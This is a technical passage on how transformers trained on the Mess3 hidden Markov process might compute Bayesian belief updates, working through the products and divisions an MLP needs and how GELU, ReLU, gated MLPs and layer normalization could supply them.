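Take two tokens, and let u be three times the newer token's correction c(z). Each entry of u is then the fraction by which that token raises or lowers a state's probability relative to one third. Let a be the same quantity for the older token, after one transition has shrunk it by ζ. For an A at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, u is (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) and a is (0.44, −0.22, −0.22). The constrained belief is

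(1 + a + u) / 3.

The exact update multiplies the older token's belief after the transition, (1 + a)/3, by the newer token's likelihood vector, (1 + u)/3, and then normalizes. Because the entries of a and of u each sum to zero, the result simplifies to

(1 + a)(1 + u) / (3(1 + m)),

where the product is entry by entry and m is the mean of the three entries of au. Multiplying out the numerator gives 1 + a + u + au. To get from the sum to the exact belief, the MLP therefore has to add au/3 and divide by 1 + m.

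| | A, A | A, B |
|---|---|---|
| constrained belief | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) |
| after adding au/3 | (0.864, 0.156, 0.156) | (0.288, 0.468, 0.156) |
| divisor, 1 + m | 1.176 | 0.912 |
| exact belief | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |

The divisor is three times the normalizer of the exact update, which was 0.392 for the second A and 0.304 for the B.

State 3 shows why the product is necessary. In both sequences, the older token lowers the state's probability by 22 percent and the newer one lowers it by 40 percent. The sum subtracts both percentages from the original probability of one third, leaving 38 percent of it. The second reduction should apply only to what remains after the first, which would leave 60 percent of 78 percent, or 46.8 percent. The product au adds back the 8.8 percentage point difference.

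For the tokens A, A, the two operations nearly cancel. Adding the product raises the value for state 1 from 0.747 to 0.864, and the division lowers it to 0.735, a net change of −0.012. At α = 0.4, the product slightly outweighs the division, and the value rises from 0.437 to 0.439. Networks trained on these two versions of Mess3 therefore need corrections of opposite signs for the same two tokens.

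If the network represents the belief along the same directions before and after the MLP, what the MLP adds along those directions only has to be the difference between the exact belief and the sum:

(au − m(1 + a + u)) / (3(1 + m)).

An MLP could approximate this difference directly, without producing 0.864 or 1.176 as separate quantities. The product and the division describe the function it has to compute, but not how it computes it. A search for one group of units that multiplies and another that divides could therefore fail even in a network that corrects the belief perfectly.

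Attention also delivers a + u, not a and u separately. The product can still be recovered, because the square of the sum contains it: (a + u)² = a² + 2au + u². The other two squares are easy to remove. Each entry of u is either 0.8 or −0.4, and for both values u² equals 0.4u + 0.32, which is linear in u. The same kind of formula holds for a². Writing s for a + u, the product at these settings is

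au = 0.5s² − 0.11s − 0.09u − 0.2084.

For two tokens, then, the MLP can obtain the product by squaring the sum and adding linear terms. One of those terms involves u alone, so the formula uses the identity of the newest token as well as the sum. That identity is available because the residual stream still contains the token's embedding.

### Longer sequences

Each additional token adds more products. With three tokens, the exact numerator contains a product for each of the three pairs and one for all three tokens. After A, A, A, the sum gives state 1 a value of 0.827. Adding all the products raises it to 1.173, which is too large to be a probability, and dividing by 1.488 lowers it to the exact probability, 0.788.

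In a run of As, the correction grows with each token:

| number of As | constrained belief in state 1 | exact belief in state 1 | correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.735 | −0.012 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.788 | −0.039 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.808 | −0.064 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.815 | −0.081 |
| a long run | 0.926 | 0.818 | −0.108 |

The decaying weights 1, 0.55, 0.303 and so on add up to 1/0.45, or 2.22, so the sum approaches 0.926, which is 2.22 times the effect of a single A.

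The table also shows the shape of the required map near a corner of the triangle. Between the first and second A, the exact belief rises 0.92 times as much as the sum. Over the next three steps, this ratio falls to 0.67, 0.44 and 0.28. The MLP therefore has to compress the corner more strongly near its tip, which fits the description of a warping that compresses some regions and stretches others.

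The correction has to depend on the direction from the centre as well as the distance. After A, B, the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.347, slightly above one third, while the exact belief gives it 0.316, slightly below. Shrinking the triangle uniformly towards its centre would move 0.347 closer to one third but never below it.

### Repairing a sum or updating a belief

The claim that MLPs carry out the belief update can mean two things. In a recursive account, the MLP receives the belief from the previous position, multiplies it by the new token's likelihoods and normalizes the result. In a corrective account, attention first adds up the separate effects of all the tokens, and the MLP then corrects the sum.

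A one-layer transformer cannot do the recursive computation, because its attention layer reads only embeddings. The MLP at the previous position produces an updated belief, but that belief goes to the unembedding, and no later position receives it. This limit hardly matters with two tokens, because the belief after one token is that token's likelihood vector, which attention can pass on. From the third token onwards, the recursion needs a belief that was itself computed with a product and a division.

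The MLP could also correct the sum only partly. It could separate out the newest token, treat the sum of the older tokens' effects as the previous belief, and perform one ordinary update. After A, A, A this would give state 1 a probability of 0.793, close to the exact 0.788 and well below the sum's 0.827. After a long run of As it would give 0.853, whereas the exact value is 0.818. One multiplication and one division would make most of the correction, but the error would grow with the length of the run. This error would therefore be easiest to detect in long runs, and a plot of the whole fractal might not show it.

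*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives a recursive account. It considers a variable with two possible values and two incoming beliefs, m₀ and m₁, about one of them. The feed-forward network combines them as

m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁)).

Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, give 0.857. The formula multiplies the two beliefs and normalizes the result, which the network can do by adding their log-odds and converting the total back into a probability with a sigmoid function. In this construction, attention retrieves the neighbour's belief and the feed-forward network performs the inference. This split is plausible where the neighbour's position already contains a belief, but in the first layer of a Mess3 network the earlier positions contain only token embeddings.

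Deeper networks can pass on partly updated beliefs, so the recursive account is at least possible for them. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a nine-layer transformer on hidden Markov processes with five states and five tokens. Each sequence came from a new process, whose transition and emission probabilities the network received at the start. Over the 20 positions used in training, the entropy of the network's predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) differed from the correct value by 0.000075 bits on average. The error grew smoothly to 0.0125 bits at length 30 and 0.029 bits at length 50. Because the error did not jump beyond the training length, the researchers take this result as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position.

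However, recursion at one token per layer would not explain this accuracy. Each layer can build on what the previous layer computed at other positions, so nine layers allow only about nine successive updates. To handle 20 or more tokens, the network has to combine the effects of several tokens within a layer, but the smooth growth of the error does not show how.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to measure how much each component contributes. They fitted a linear probe for the entropy of the exact belief to the residual stream before each attention layer and each MLP, then applied the same probe afterwards. The MLPs reduced the probe error most, and they concluded that MLPs perform most of the numerical update while attention mainly routes information. Like the one-layer result, this attributes the nonlinear work to the MLPs, but it does not distinguish recursion from repair, because either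 would improve the probe's estimate. Entropy also does not fully identify a belief. In Mess3, rearranging a belief's probabilities leaves its entropy unchanged but changes the token predictions. The figure's caption describes both negative and positive changes as improvements, which adds some doubt about the result.

### Whether the sum determines the belief

In the corrective account, the MLP computes the exact belief from the sum that attention produces. This is possible only if all sequences with the same sum also have the same exact belief.

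For positive ζ, the answer depends on whether ζ is above or below one half. *Golden gaskets*, by Broomhead, Montaldi and Sidorov, studies a family of fractals with the same structure as the possible sums. Each fractal consists of three copies of itself, shrunk towards the corners of a triangle by a common factor λ, which here equals ζ. If λ is below one half, the copies are disjoint at every scale, so every history has its own region and a continuous function can in principle send each sum to the correct belief. In Mess3, ζ is below one half only when x is greater than 1/6.

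Above one half, the copies overlap, though only modestly at x = 0.15, where ζ = 0.55. From λ = 2/3 upwards, they cover the original triangle completely. At x = 0.05, the value Farrugia-Roberts used in his four-layer networks, ζ is 0.85 and the sums of long sequences would fill a solid triangle.

When ζ = 0.55 and a long history contains only As and Bs, the sum gives state 1 a value between 0.437 and 0.926 if the newest token is an A, and between 0.037 and 0.526 if it is a B. These ranges overlap, so a value between 0.437 and 0.526 is compatible with either token. The exact belief still separates the two cases, because state 1 is always at least as likely as state 2 after an A and at most as likely after a B.

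When ζ is 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, some different short sequences produce exactly the same sum. At this value 1 = ζ + ζ², so the newest token weighs exactly as much as the two tokens before it combined. Broomhead and colleagues, who call the ratio λ, show that this equality gives the fractal an unusually regular structure. In Mess3, ζ has this value when x is about 0.127. With that x and α = 0.6, the sequences B, B, A and A, A, B both produce the sum (0.467, 0.467, 0.067), but their exact beliefs are (0.436, 0.418, 0.145) and (0.418, 0.436, 0.145). An MLP that used only the sum would have to give the same answer for both.

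At ζ = 0.55, no two different finite sequences have exactly the same sum. If two sequences of the same length did, 0.55 would solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. The only nonzero fractions that can solve such an equation are 1 and −1, and 0.55 is 11/20. A similar argument covers sequences of different lengths. Strictly speaking, the exact belief is therefore a function of the sum even here.

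That function is too irregular to be very useful. After B, B, B, A, the sum is (0.464, 0.472, 0.064) and the exact belief is (0.441, 0.412, 0.147). After A, A, A, B, the first two entries are swapped in both. From the first sequence to the second, the sum's entry for state 1 rises by 0.008, but the exact probability of state 1 falls by 0.029. For longer sequences, the sums can be arbitrarily close together while the exact beliefs are not. An MLP is a continuous function of its input, so it cannot compute the correct belief from the sum for all of these sequences.

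The MLP can avoid this problem by using other information in the residual stream. The newest token is the most useful addition because it distinguishes B, B, B, A from A, A, A, B. Position can distinguish sequences of different lengths, but it doesn't help here because both sequences have four tokens.

Knowing the newest token does not remove every ambiguity. If another A follows both sequences, they end in the same token again. The sums now give state 1 values of 0.672 and 0.676, but the exact probabilities are 0.660 and 0.644, still in the opposite order. The discrepancy is about half as large as before. Knowing the last two tokens would resolve this pair too, but a smaller ambiguity about the third-most-recent token would remain. As sequences get longer, an exact correction would need more and more of the past alongside the sum.

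Exact beliefs can also overlap, but this doesn't make predictions worse. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) explains that overlap occurs when two different earlier beliefs, followed by different tokens, lead to the same new belief. The predictor can no longer tell which history occurred, but both histories give the same probabilities for future tokens. Overlap in the constrained sum is more damaging because it merges histories that give different probabilities.

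*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a related loss of information in networks trained to infer the value of a common cause, or parent, from its effects, or children. The one functional attention layer averages the tokens it receives, with weights fixed by position. After attention, the direction that represents the belief has only three values (positive, negative, and zero when the children disagree), while the correct belief has five. A second child that agrees with the first does not change the value, so the direction represents which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is. Later parts of the network cannot recover that amount from this direction alone.

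For Mess3, the overlap has little effect on predictions. A network that returned the same belief after B, B, B, A and A, A, A, B would be wrong about the probability of an A by only about 0.003 in each case, so training on next-token prediction puts little pressure on the MLP to resolve the overlap exactly. Piotrowski and colleagues do not report whether the MLP uses the newest token separately from the sum. They observe that distinct regions stay apart, which suggests that it does, since the sum alone would mix some of them, but errors this small could easily go unnoticed in a plot.

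A trained network may also never reach the exact belief. Farrugia-Roberts explained the late rise in probe error in his longest run this way. In his simple model, the activations pass close to the exact representation and then converge on a different one nearby. He devised the model after about 50 million training steps, and it correctly predicted that the error would later level off. But a simplified version did not fit the measured curve. The network also had four layers, so the result is only indirect evidence about the one-layer MLP.

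## How an MLP can multiply

The correction the MLP has to make contains products of the tokens' effects, which an ordinary MLP can compute only through its GELU or ReLU nonlinearity. Several papers give explicit weights that make an MLP multiply. The numbers below are calculated from hand-chosen weights of this kind, not measured in a trained network.

### A product gate from four GELU units

An old identity turns a product into two squares:

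xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

Here x and y are any two linear functions of the MLP's input (x is not the Mess3 parameter in this section). The matrix W₁ can form x + y and x − y, the hidden units only have to square each one, and W₂ can subtract the second square from the first and divide by 4.

GELU does this approximately near zero. Since GELU(t) = tΦ(t),

GELU(t) + GELU(−t) = t(2Φ(t) − 1) = t·erf(t/√2),

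where erf is the error function. For positive t, erf(t/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within t of zero. For small t that probability is about 2t/√(2π), so the two units together give about 2t²/√(2π), or 0.80t². For large t the probability is close to 1 and the sum grows like t instead of t².

The gate therefore shrinks its inputs by a small factor λ, squares them, and scales the result back up:

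xy ≈ √(2π)/(8λ²) × [GELU(λ(x + y)) + GELU(−λ(x + y)) − GELU(λ(x − y)) − GELU(−λ(x − y))].

The error comes from the next term of the series, t·erf(t/√2) = (2/√(2π))(t² − t⁴/6 + …). The fourth powers combine as (x + y)⁴ − (x − y)⁴ = 8xy(x² + y²), so the gate's output is approximately

xy(1 − λ²(x² + y²)/3).

For x = y = 0.5 the correct product is 0.25, and the gate gives:

| λ | output | relative error | output weight |
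|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.214 | 14% | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.2463 | 1.5% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2496 | 0.17% | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.249996 | 0.0017% | 3,133 |

Once λ is small, cutting the error by a factor of 100 multiplies the output weight by 100. The weight must be large because the units' outputs almost cancel. At λ = 0.1, the first two units produce 0.0540 and −0.0460, the other two produce zero, and the gate multiplies the remaining 0.0080 by 31. If the first unit's output weight were off by 1 percent, the result would be off by 7 percent. At λ = 1, it would be off by about 1 percent. Using several copies of the gate reduces the output weight each one needs, to about 4 for eight copies at λ = 0.1.

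Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) proved in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that four hidden units can approximate a product arbitrarily well with any smooth nonlinear function. If the function has no curvature at zero, a bias moves the inputs to a point where it is curved. They concede that stochastic gradient descent cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, but note that shrinking the inputs by a factor of about 10 (the third row of the table) already works reasonably well.

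A version with three units appears in Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*:

xy ≈ √(π/2) × [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)].

They use it to show that a single transformer layer can multiply, as one step of an algorithm for linear regression. Their proof makes the x² term in the series for GELU twice as large as it should be, but the gate is correct. It uses one unit fewer than the four-unit gate but needs an output weight four times as large, which is 125 when the inputs are scaled by 0.1. At that scale, x = y = 0.5 gives 0.2493, compared with the exact product of 0.25.

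Two units can be enough. Because GELU(t) = t/2 + (t/2)·erf(t/√2), the difference GELU(λ(x + y)) − GELU(λ(x − y)) equals λy plus half of the bracket in the four-unit gate. Subtracting λy and doubling the output weight gives exactly the same function as that gate. The MLP doesn't have to subtract λy itself, because y is still in the residual stream and any later linear map can remove it. Searching a trained network's weights only for groups of four units could therefore miss a product.

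*Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (Yakovlev and Puchkin, 2025) proves that a GELU gate with one hidden layer, at most four units and at most twelve nonzero weights can approximate both the product and its derivatives. The weights grow as a power of the required accuracy. Software often replaces Φ with a formula based on the hyperbolic tangent, which is the default in the numerical library JAX. This hardly affects the gate, changing the example at λ = 1 from 0.2139 to 0.2138.

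Layer normalization matters more, because it divides the MLP's input by a standard deviation that varies from one input to the next. A product of two rescaled inputs is therefore off by the square of that standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this by writing a very large number and its approximate negative into two spare entries of the vector. These two numbers largely determine the standard deviation, so it stays almost constant.

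### How accurate the product has to be in Mess3

For two tokens at α = 0.6 and a decay factor of 0.55, the missing product was au = 0.5s² − 0.11s − 0.09u − 0.2084. Here a and u are the effects of the older and newer tokens, and s = a + u is the sum from attention. The only nonlinear term is the square of s, so two GELU units per state can supply it, or six for all three states.

After A, A, the entry of s for state 1 is 1.24. With λ = 0.5, the approximate square makes the value for state 1 too low by 0.015 before the division, which is more than the 0.012 net change the MLP has to make. With λ = 0.1, the error falls to 0.0007, and the output weight is about 21.

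These figures assume that the rest of the MLP treats the approximate square as exact, but a trained MLP need not do so. For sequences of two tokens, each entry of s takes only four values (1.24, 0.58, 0.04 and −0.62), so any curve that passes through the right four points works as well as a parabola. Other units can also correct the error of a crude square. Longer sequences produce more values and so constrain the network more, but it still only has to be right on the inputs that occur.

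### Exact products with a discrete token

In the exact update, one factor of each product depends on the token, and there are only three tokens. Multiplying by something that is either 0 or 1 amounts to choosing whether to keep the other factor, and ReLU can do that without any approximation. Write [token is z] for the number that is 1 if the new token is z and 0 otherwise. Entry j of the unnormalized update is then

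Σ ReLU((ηT(z))ⱼ − 1 + [token is z]), summed over the three tokens z.

Each term needs one hidden unit, so three states and three tokens require nine. For the token that arrived, the −1 and the 1 cancel, and ReLU leaves (ηT(z))ⱼ unchanged because a probability is never negative. For the other two tokens, the input is a probability minus 1, which is never positive, so the output is zero.

Take the observer who has seen an A, with belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and now sees a B:

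| input to the units | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| for A: ηT(A) − 1 | −0.712 | −0.948 | −0.948 |
| for B: ηT(B) − 1 + 1 | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| for C: ηT(C) − 1 | −0.904 | −0.948 | −0.844 |
| sum after ReLU | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |

The last row is the exact numerator. The method works for any hidden Markov process, including those with no single likelihood vector per token, because it only requires ηT(z) to be linear in the belief. Mess3 can be handled with even fewer units. The likelihood of a token in state j is 0.6 if the token matches the state and 0.2 otherwise, so the numerator is 0.2(ηT)ⱼ plus 0.4(ηT)ⱼ[token is j]. The first term is linear, so only the second needs gating, with one unit per state.

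Lin and colleagues describe a related shortcut for inputs that are all zeros and ones. The product of several bits is 1 only if their sum equals the number of bits, and one steep sigmoid unit can check this.

The catch is that the previous belief and the token must both be present in the MLP's input. A one-layer network has the exact previous belief only for the first two tokens. It can still use the same gate on the sum of the older tokens' effects, a, which it can obtain by removing the newest token's contribution from the attention output. Each entry of u is 0.8 if the newest token matches the state and −0.4 otherwise, so

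aⱼuⱼ = −0.4aⱼ + 1.2aⱼ[token is j].

Three ReLU units compute the second term exactly, once a constant is added to keep their inputs positive when the units should be on. They provide the multiplication for the partial repair described earlier, but do not compute the products among the older tokens, whose effects attention has already added together. For these products, the MLP of a one-layer network has to approximate a nonlinear function of continuous values.

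GELU can approximate the gate very closely. For large k, GELU(kt)/k is close to ReLU(t), and the difference is |t|Φ(−k|t|), which never exceeds 0.17/k. But some of the probabilities are small and lie close to ReLU's kink, so the error can be large relative to them. With k = 10, the value 0.052 in the table would come out as 0.036.

The remedy is to keep every unit away from the kink. Adding 1 to the wanted value, pushing the unwanted ones below −1, and subtracting 1 at the end gives

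Σ GELU(k[(ηT(z))ⱼ + 1 − 3(1 − [token is z])])/k − 1, again summed over z.

Every unit now receives an input above k or below −k, so the total error for a state is at most 3Φ(−k). This bound is 0.0001 for k = 4 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 6. At k = 4, the largest input weight is 12 and the output weights are 0.25. The four-unit product gate would need output weights in the millions to reach an error of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the earlier example.

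Akyürek and colleagues use a large positive bias to make GELU act as a linear function and a large negative one to switch a unit off. Yakovlev and Puchkin use the same scaled GELU to build a function that clips its input to a fixed range, and show that the error away from the corners falls exponentially with the square of the scale.

### Products of continuous values with ReLU

Shai and colleagues used ReLU in their four-layer Mess3 networks, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not name the activation function of their one-layer networks. It therefore matters whether ReLU can also multiply two continuous values.

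The four-unit gate fails with ReLU. For positive x and y, the bracket in the gate becomes 2λ times the smaller of the two numbers. Shrinking the inputs doesn't help, because ReLU(λt) = λReLU(t) for positive λ, so the kink has the same shape at every scale. A ReLU network has to approximate a square by joining many straight segments, since those are all it can produce.

An efficient way of doing so comes from Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. It starts from a tooth-shaped function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half and falls back to 0 over the second:

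g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1).

Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time. If gₛ is the result of s applications, then

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ,

with an error of at most 1/4ᵐ⁺¹. For x = 0.3, the successive teeth have heights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the approximation goes from 0.3 to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.094, while the correct square is 0.09. Each further application makes the error bound four times smaller. Products then follow from xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. (Yarotsky's printed formula for inputs up to a size M has the factor M²/8 where it should have 2M², and taken literally it returns a sixteenth of the product.)

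The construction needs a new hidden layer for each application of g. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) calculates that squaring a number with an error of 0.001 takes at most five hidden layers of at most five units each. A related network in *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) keeps all its weights below a fixed bound whatever the accuracy, but needs more units and layers to be more accurate. The GELU gate has a fixed number of units and needs larger weights instead.

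An MLP in a transformer has only one hidden layer, so Yarotsky's construction would need several transformer layers. Four layers would allow four applications of g and an error of about 0.001. But a single hidden layer can approximate the square on the interval from 0 to 1 equally well with 16 ReLU units, which give 16 segments. For a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, 16 units for (x + y)² and 16 for (x − y)² keep the error below 0.001, with output weights of at most about 0.5. Three such products would take 96 of the 256 hidden units in the Mess3 networks.

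Depth is an advantage only at high accuracy. Yarotsky proves that for a network of fixed depth, the number of units needed to approximate any smooth nonlinear function grows at least as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the error. With one hidden layer, it grows at least as fast as 1/√ε, so making the error 100 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.

### Gated and bilinear MLPs

Some transformers have MLPs that multiply by design. A bilinear MLP applies two different matrices to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

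MLP(h) = W₂((W₁h) ⊙ (Vh)).

One hidden unit then computes xy exactly, without needing a small scale or a large weight. If the MLP's input contains the previous belief and the token, three units can compute the numerator of the Mess3 update, because one matrix can produce ηT and the other the likelihood vector.

A gated MLP, a type common in current language models, applies a nonlinear function to one of the two factors: W₂(g(W₁h) ⊙ (Vh)). This costs at most one extra unit per product. For both GELU and ReLU, g(x) − g(−x) = x, so

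g(x)·y − g(−x)·y = xy

holds exactly for inputs of any size. In such a network, multiplication would be no obstacle to an exact update, although the division would remain. Shai and colleagues used ordinary MLPs, however, and Piotrowski and colleagues describe their architecture as conventional, so the Mess3 results concern networks that have to build any product from GELU or ReLU units.

### From constructions to trained networks

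These constructions all show what an MLP can compute with suitable weights. Akyürek and colleagues note that their proofs establish what a transformer can "implement (though not necessarily learn)". They also trained networks on linear regression and found that the networks' predictions closely matched those of standard algorithms. This evidence comes from predictions and from quantities decoded from activations, so it does not show that the trained weights contain the three-unit gate.

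A trained network can solve a task differently from a hand-built one. Shai and colleagues found that the network they trained on RRXOR represents beliefs linearly, which the hand-built network described earlier does not.

The need for large weights is only a weak reason to doubt that training would find an accurate product gate. Neither Shai and colleagues nor Piotrowski and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and a large weight can be split among many units. Any limit on the number of units or the size of the weights leaves some error in a product of continuous values, which fits Farrugia-Roberts's suggestion that a transformer of fixed size settles near the exact belief rather than on it.

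None of these works identifies a product gate in the weights of a trained GELU or ReLU MLP. The nearest case is in *KAN 2.0* (2024), which studies Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. These learn a separate one-variable function for each connection and add up the results. After training on examples of f(x, y) = xy, one such network used the difference of two squares, the same identity as the four-unit gate. *KAN 2.0* describes this as far from obvious from the trained network and proposes a variant with explicit multiplication nodes. The example shows that training can find the identity when the product itself is the target and the network can learn a square directly. A Mess3 network, by contrast, has fixed activation functions and is trained to predict the next token.

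Networks trained on other arithmetic, such as modular addition, may offer closer parallels. In a Mess3 network, a search for specific groups of units could easily miss a product spread over dozens of them. One could instead change the older evidence in the MLP's input by a fixed amount and measure whether the effect on the output depends on the newest token. If it does, the MLP is combining the two nonlinearly, whichever units are involved. But the effect of older evidence on the exact belief also depends on the newest token, so the test could not show whether the network computes a separate product and then divides, or approximates the finished correction directly.

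## How a transformer can divide, or avoid dividing

The exact update ends by dividing by the normalizer d. A linear map could do this division if d were constant, so the difficulty depends on how much d varies across contexts.

At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the normalizer for an A is 0.26 + 0.22p, where p is the probability of state 1 before the update. It lies between 0.26 and 0.48, but the beliefs that Mess3 sequences can reach only give values from 0.28 to 0.44. At α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the settings Shai and colleagues used, the normalizer lies between 0.114 and 0.773, and the reachable beliefs cover nearly all of that range.

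Over a narrow range, 1/d is almost a straight line. For d between 0.26 and 0.48, the best straight-line approximation is off by at most 4.6 percent, so the probabilities in a belief computed with it would add up to between 0.954 and 1.046. For d between 0.114 and 0.773, the error reaches 38 percent. A network trained at the first setting could treat the division as a small correction, but one trained at the second needs a clearly nonlinear function.

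If the transformer divides only at the end of the sequence, the divisor is the probability of the whole sequence, which has a wider range than a single-step normalizer. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the largest single-step normalizer is less than twice the smallest, but ten As in a row are about 23 times as probable as ten tokens that cycle through A, B and C.

### Dividing inside the MLP

One option is to approximate 1/d directly with a piecewise linear function, in which each ReLU unit adds a bend. Three segments keep the error below 1 percent over the narrow range, and seven do so over the wide range. The Mess3 networks have 256 hidden units, far more than either approximation needs.

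The reciprocal still has to multiply the numerators, which calls for a product gate and, if the network does it literally, a second hidden layer. In Mess3 most of this multiplication is unnecessary. For the state that matches the token, the updated probability at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 simplifies to

p′ = 1.5 − 0.3/d.

For a second A, d = 0.392 and this gives 0.735, the correct value. The other two states share the remaining probability. Their new probabilities differ by 0.11(p₂ − p₃)/d, where p₂ and p₃ are their probabilities before the update. Only in this difference does 1/d multiply a quantity that varies.

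The other option is to start with a rough guess r for 1/d and improve it by replacing r with

r(2 − dr).

This is Newton's method for reciprocals. If dr differs from 1 by e, then after one step it differs from 1 by e². For example, if d = 0.392 and the guess is r = 2.7, then dr is 1.0584, which is 5.8 percent too high. The next guess is 2.7 × 0.9416 = 2.542. The correct reciprocal is 2.551, so the error has fallen to 0.3 percent. Another step would reduce it to about 0.001 percent.

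| | α = 0.6, x = 0.15 | α = 0.85, x = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| range of d | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.114 to 0.773 |
| largest d divided by smallest | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| error of the best straight line | 4.6% | 38% |
| segments for an error below 1% | 3 | 7 |
| Newton steps for an error below 1% | 2 | 4 |

The first Newton step needs no MLP, because with a constant initial guess it is linear in d (here 5.4 − 7.29d). Each later step has two multiplications in sequence and would need two MLPs. At the wide range, the three steps after the first would need six MLPs, but the network of Shai and colleagues has four. Iterating also has little benefit for a single number like d, since one hidden layer can fit 1/d directly. It would make more sense in a deep network with very few units per layer.

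Neither option gives the exact reciprocal. A ReLU network approximates the curve 1/d with straight segments, which can match it only at isolated points, so the network would have a small error even if its numerators were perfect. This would be one source of the lasting error that Farrugia-Roberts suspects in finite transformers.

### Layer normalization as a divider

Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, not by their sum. Multiplying the whole vector by a positive factor leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. This is useful for belief updating because the undivided numerators differ from the belief only by a positive factor.

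The output of layer normalization is not a probability distribution, however, because before the learned scales and offsets its entries average zero, so some are negative. Normalizing the three numerators on their own would also lose information. The numerators are (0.2, 0.067, 0.067) after one A and (0.288, 0.052, 0.052) after two. Layer normalization turns both into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), although the belief in state 1 is 0.6 after one A and 0.735 after two.

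Akyürek and colleagues avoid this loss by using extra entries of the vector. They needed division for a method of linear regression that updates a matrix inverse after each example, and they proved that one transformer layer can do it. To divide a set of numbers y by a number c, the attention output places three things in the vector:

- c times a large number N, in one entry;
- the numbers y, each divided by another large number M;
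- the negative of the sum of all these, in one further entry, so that the mean is zero.

The two large entries then almost entirely determine the standard deviation, which is about Nc√(2/L) for a vector of length L. Layer normalization divides every entry by this standard deviation, so the entries that held y/M now hold y/c times a known constant, which the first linear map of the MLP removes. Because a standard deviation is never negative, the construction divides by the absolute value of c, but this makes no difference for a belief, since c is a probability.

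Beliefs are an unusually easy case because c is the sum of the numerators. N and M don't have to be large. For example, with N = 1, M = 10 and a vector of 64 entries, the nonzero entries after A, A are 0.392, 0.0288, 0.0052, 0.0052 and −0.4312. The standard deviation of all 64 entries is 0.0729. Dividing 0.0288 by it and multiplying by 1.86 gives 0.735, the exact belief in state 1. The same constant correctly gives 0.513 for state 2 after A, B, and the error for any belief is at most about 0.1 percent. An accurate product gate needs output weights many times larger.

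This division works only if the rest of the vector is small. A token or position embedding does not share the factor c, so a large one changes the standard deviation and makes the quotient wrong. The numerators must also be computed before the normalization. In a one-layer network, the normalization before the MLP comes too early for products that the MLP computes. A final normalization before the unembedding would come late enough, and so would most of those in a deeper network. But the normalized vector goes only to the attention layer or MLP that follows, so a network that needs the divided belief in its residual stream has to write it back.

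Shai and colleagues fitted their probe before and after the final layer normalization in the four-layer Mess3 network. The mean squared error was 0.0004 before and 0.0003 after, and the fractal looked much the same. If the activations before the normalization had contained only undivided numerators, whose total varies almost sevenfold at these settings, a linear probe should have done noticeably worse there. This network therefore probably does not divide in the final normalization. The comparison does not show whether the four MLPs do the division or the eight earlier normalizations contribute.

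### Adding logarithms

Logarithms turn products into sums, and a softmax turns the sums back into probabilities. If the hidden state never changed (x = 0), these two steps would be enough for the whole inference. At α = 0.6, each A raises the score of state 1 relative to the other two by the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. After three As the lead is 3.30, and the softmax of (3.30, 0, 0) is the exact belief, (0.931, 0.034, 0.034). The transformer doesn't have to multiply two beliefs or divide by d, and the scores are a plain sum over past tokens, which attention is well suited to compute.

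State changes break this because the transition mixes probabilities, not their logarithms. The transition is linear only in probabilities and the evidence update only in logarithms, so at every token an exact update would have to exponentiate the scores, apply the transition matrix, take logarithms again and add the new log-likelihoods.

The transition shrinks large leads in the scores proportionally more than small ones. At x = 0.15, it reduces a lead of 1.10 to 0.61, which is 56 percent of its original size, and a lead of 2.20 to 1.10, which is 50 percent. No lead exceeds 1.54 after the transition. For moderate leads, the fraction that remains is close to the decay factor ζ = 0.55, so a transformer could ignore the variation and multiply every token's log-likelihood by ζ at each step.

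The resulting sum needs nothing new from attention. Apart from a constant that the softmax cancels, it is the constrained belief multiplied by 2.75, the ratio between the difference in log-likelihoods (1.10) and the difference in likelihoods (0.4). Passing it through a softmax gives:

| tokens | constrained belief | softmax of 2.75 times it | exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.733, 0.134, 0.134) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) |
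| A, B | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) | (0.314, 0.515, 0.172) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| A, A, A | (0.827, 0.086, 0.086) | (0.793, 0.104, 0.104) | (0.788, 0.106, 0.106) |
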